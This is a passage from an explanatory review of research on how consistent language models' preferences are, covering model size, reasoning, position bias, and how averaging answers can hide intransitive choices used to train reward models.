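A utility function is often good enough to summarise a model's average ranking of varied outcomes, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the model prefers one option over another, or to what the model will choose when the options are close or the wording changes.

### Do larger models and reasoning help?

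The evidence that consistency grows with size is mixed. The best evidence for it comes from Mazeika and colleagues' 23 models, and Chawla and colleagues' results partly agree. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest of Chawla and colleagues' models, had the largest excess violations on all four lists, and Gemma 4 31B had smaller excess violations than Gemma 3 12B on every list. But GPT-OSS 20B did much better than the larger Qwen 3.6 35B on moral dilemmas. These models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the cause.

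Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency didn't improve steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 60.0% consistent series, did better than the full GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more consistent.

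The answer also depends on what one measures. In Buchanan and Foster's study, transitivity rose from 0.994 in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.000 in the 70B model, and from 0.957 in Qwen 3 8B to 0.983 in the 14B model. In both families, however, the larger model had more position bias and reacted more to an irrelevant third option.

Decisiveness could explain part of this pattern. If a model answers close to 50–50, its majority choices are mostly chance, and no utility function can predict them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, which would make their rankings more predictable even if their underlying preferences were no more consistent. A decisive model can also have a strong bias towards whichever option comes first.

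Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning raised the share of consistent series in five of them, by up to 33 percentage points, but lowered it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Part of the improvement may come from flatter series, since reasoning made series from all three GPT-5.4 models less likely to show a significant upward trend. Reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency, since OLMo 3 7B reasons before answering and still had the largest violations in the study that tested it. Wasson and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster tested models only without reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that reason.

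### What averaging hides

Averaging can create consistency that none of the original answers had. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of answers, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture of orderings. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, but the average rankings matched none of the individual sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged answers fitted a mixture of orderings, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

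This happens because opposite violations cancel out. Suppose a model's probabilities around the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A add up to 2.2 in one set and 0.8 in another. The first total is above 2, the limit for any mixture. In the second set, the probabilities in the opposite direction add up to 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so that set also breaks the limit. But the average of the two sets is 1.5 in both directions, which is within the limit.

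Whether averaging is a mistake depends on how someone will use the result. Asking in both orders and averaging is a sensible repair if an analyst wants to remove position bias. It is misleading if the model will later act on single answers, because a single answer still includes the bias. Chawla and colleagues also point out that two models can have similar average rankings while some of their underlying orderings disagree. Two models that look alike in a published comparison could therefore give a user quite different advice.

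Developers already use language models' judgements to train and steer other systems. Ford and colleagues describe systems that turn a person's written preferences into numerical utilities, then use those utilities to choose items or plan further questions. In some training methods, one model labels which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from the labels. The reward model's scores can't represent a cycle, so their consistency is no evidence that the labels were consistent. Wording, order or question format may have decided the close cases.

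Before averaging a model's answers, a developer can test whether they agree across orders, wordings and formats. If they don't, collecting more answers in the same format won't help, because repetition reduces random error but not systematic disagreement. Ford and colleagues recommend comparing the model's judgements with those of real people where possible.

Developers can also train a model towards a utility function they have chosen. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B for two levels of risk aversion, and report that its choices matched both targets closely. Developers who do this don't have to work out which of the model's earlier preferences to keep, because the chosen function replaces them.
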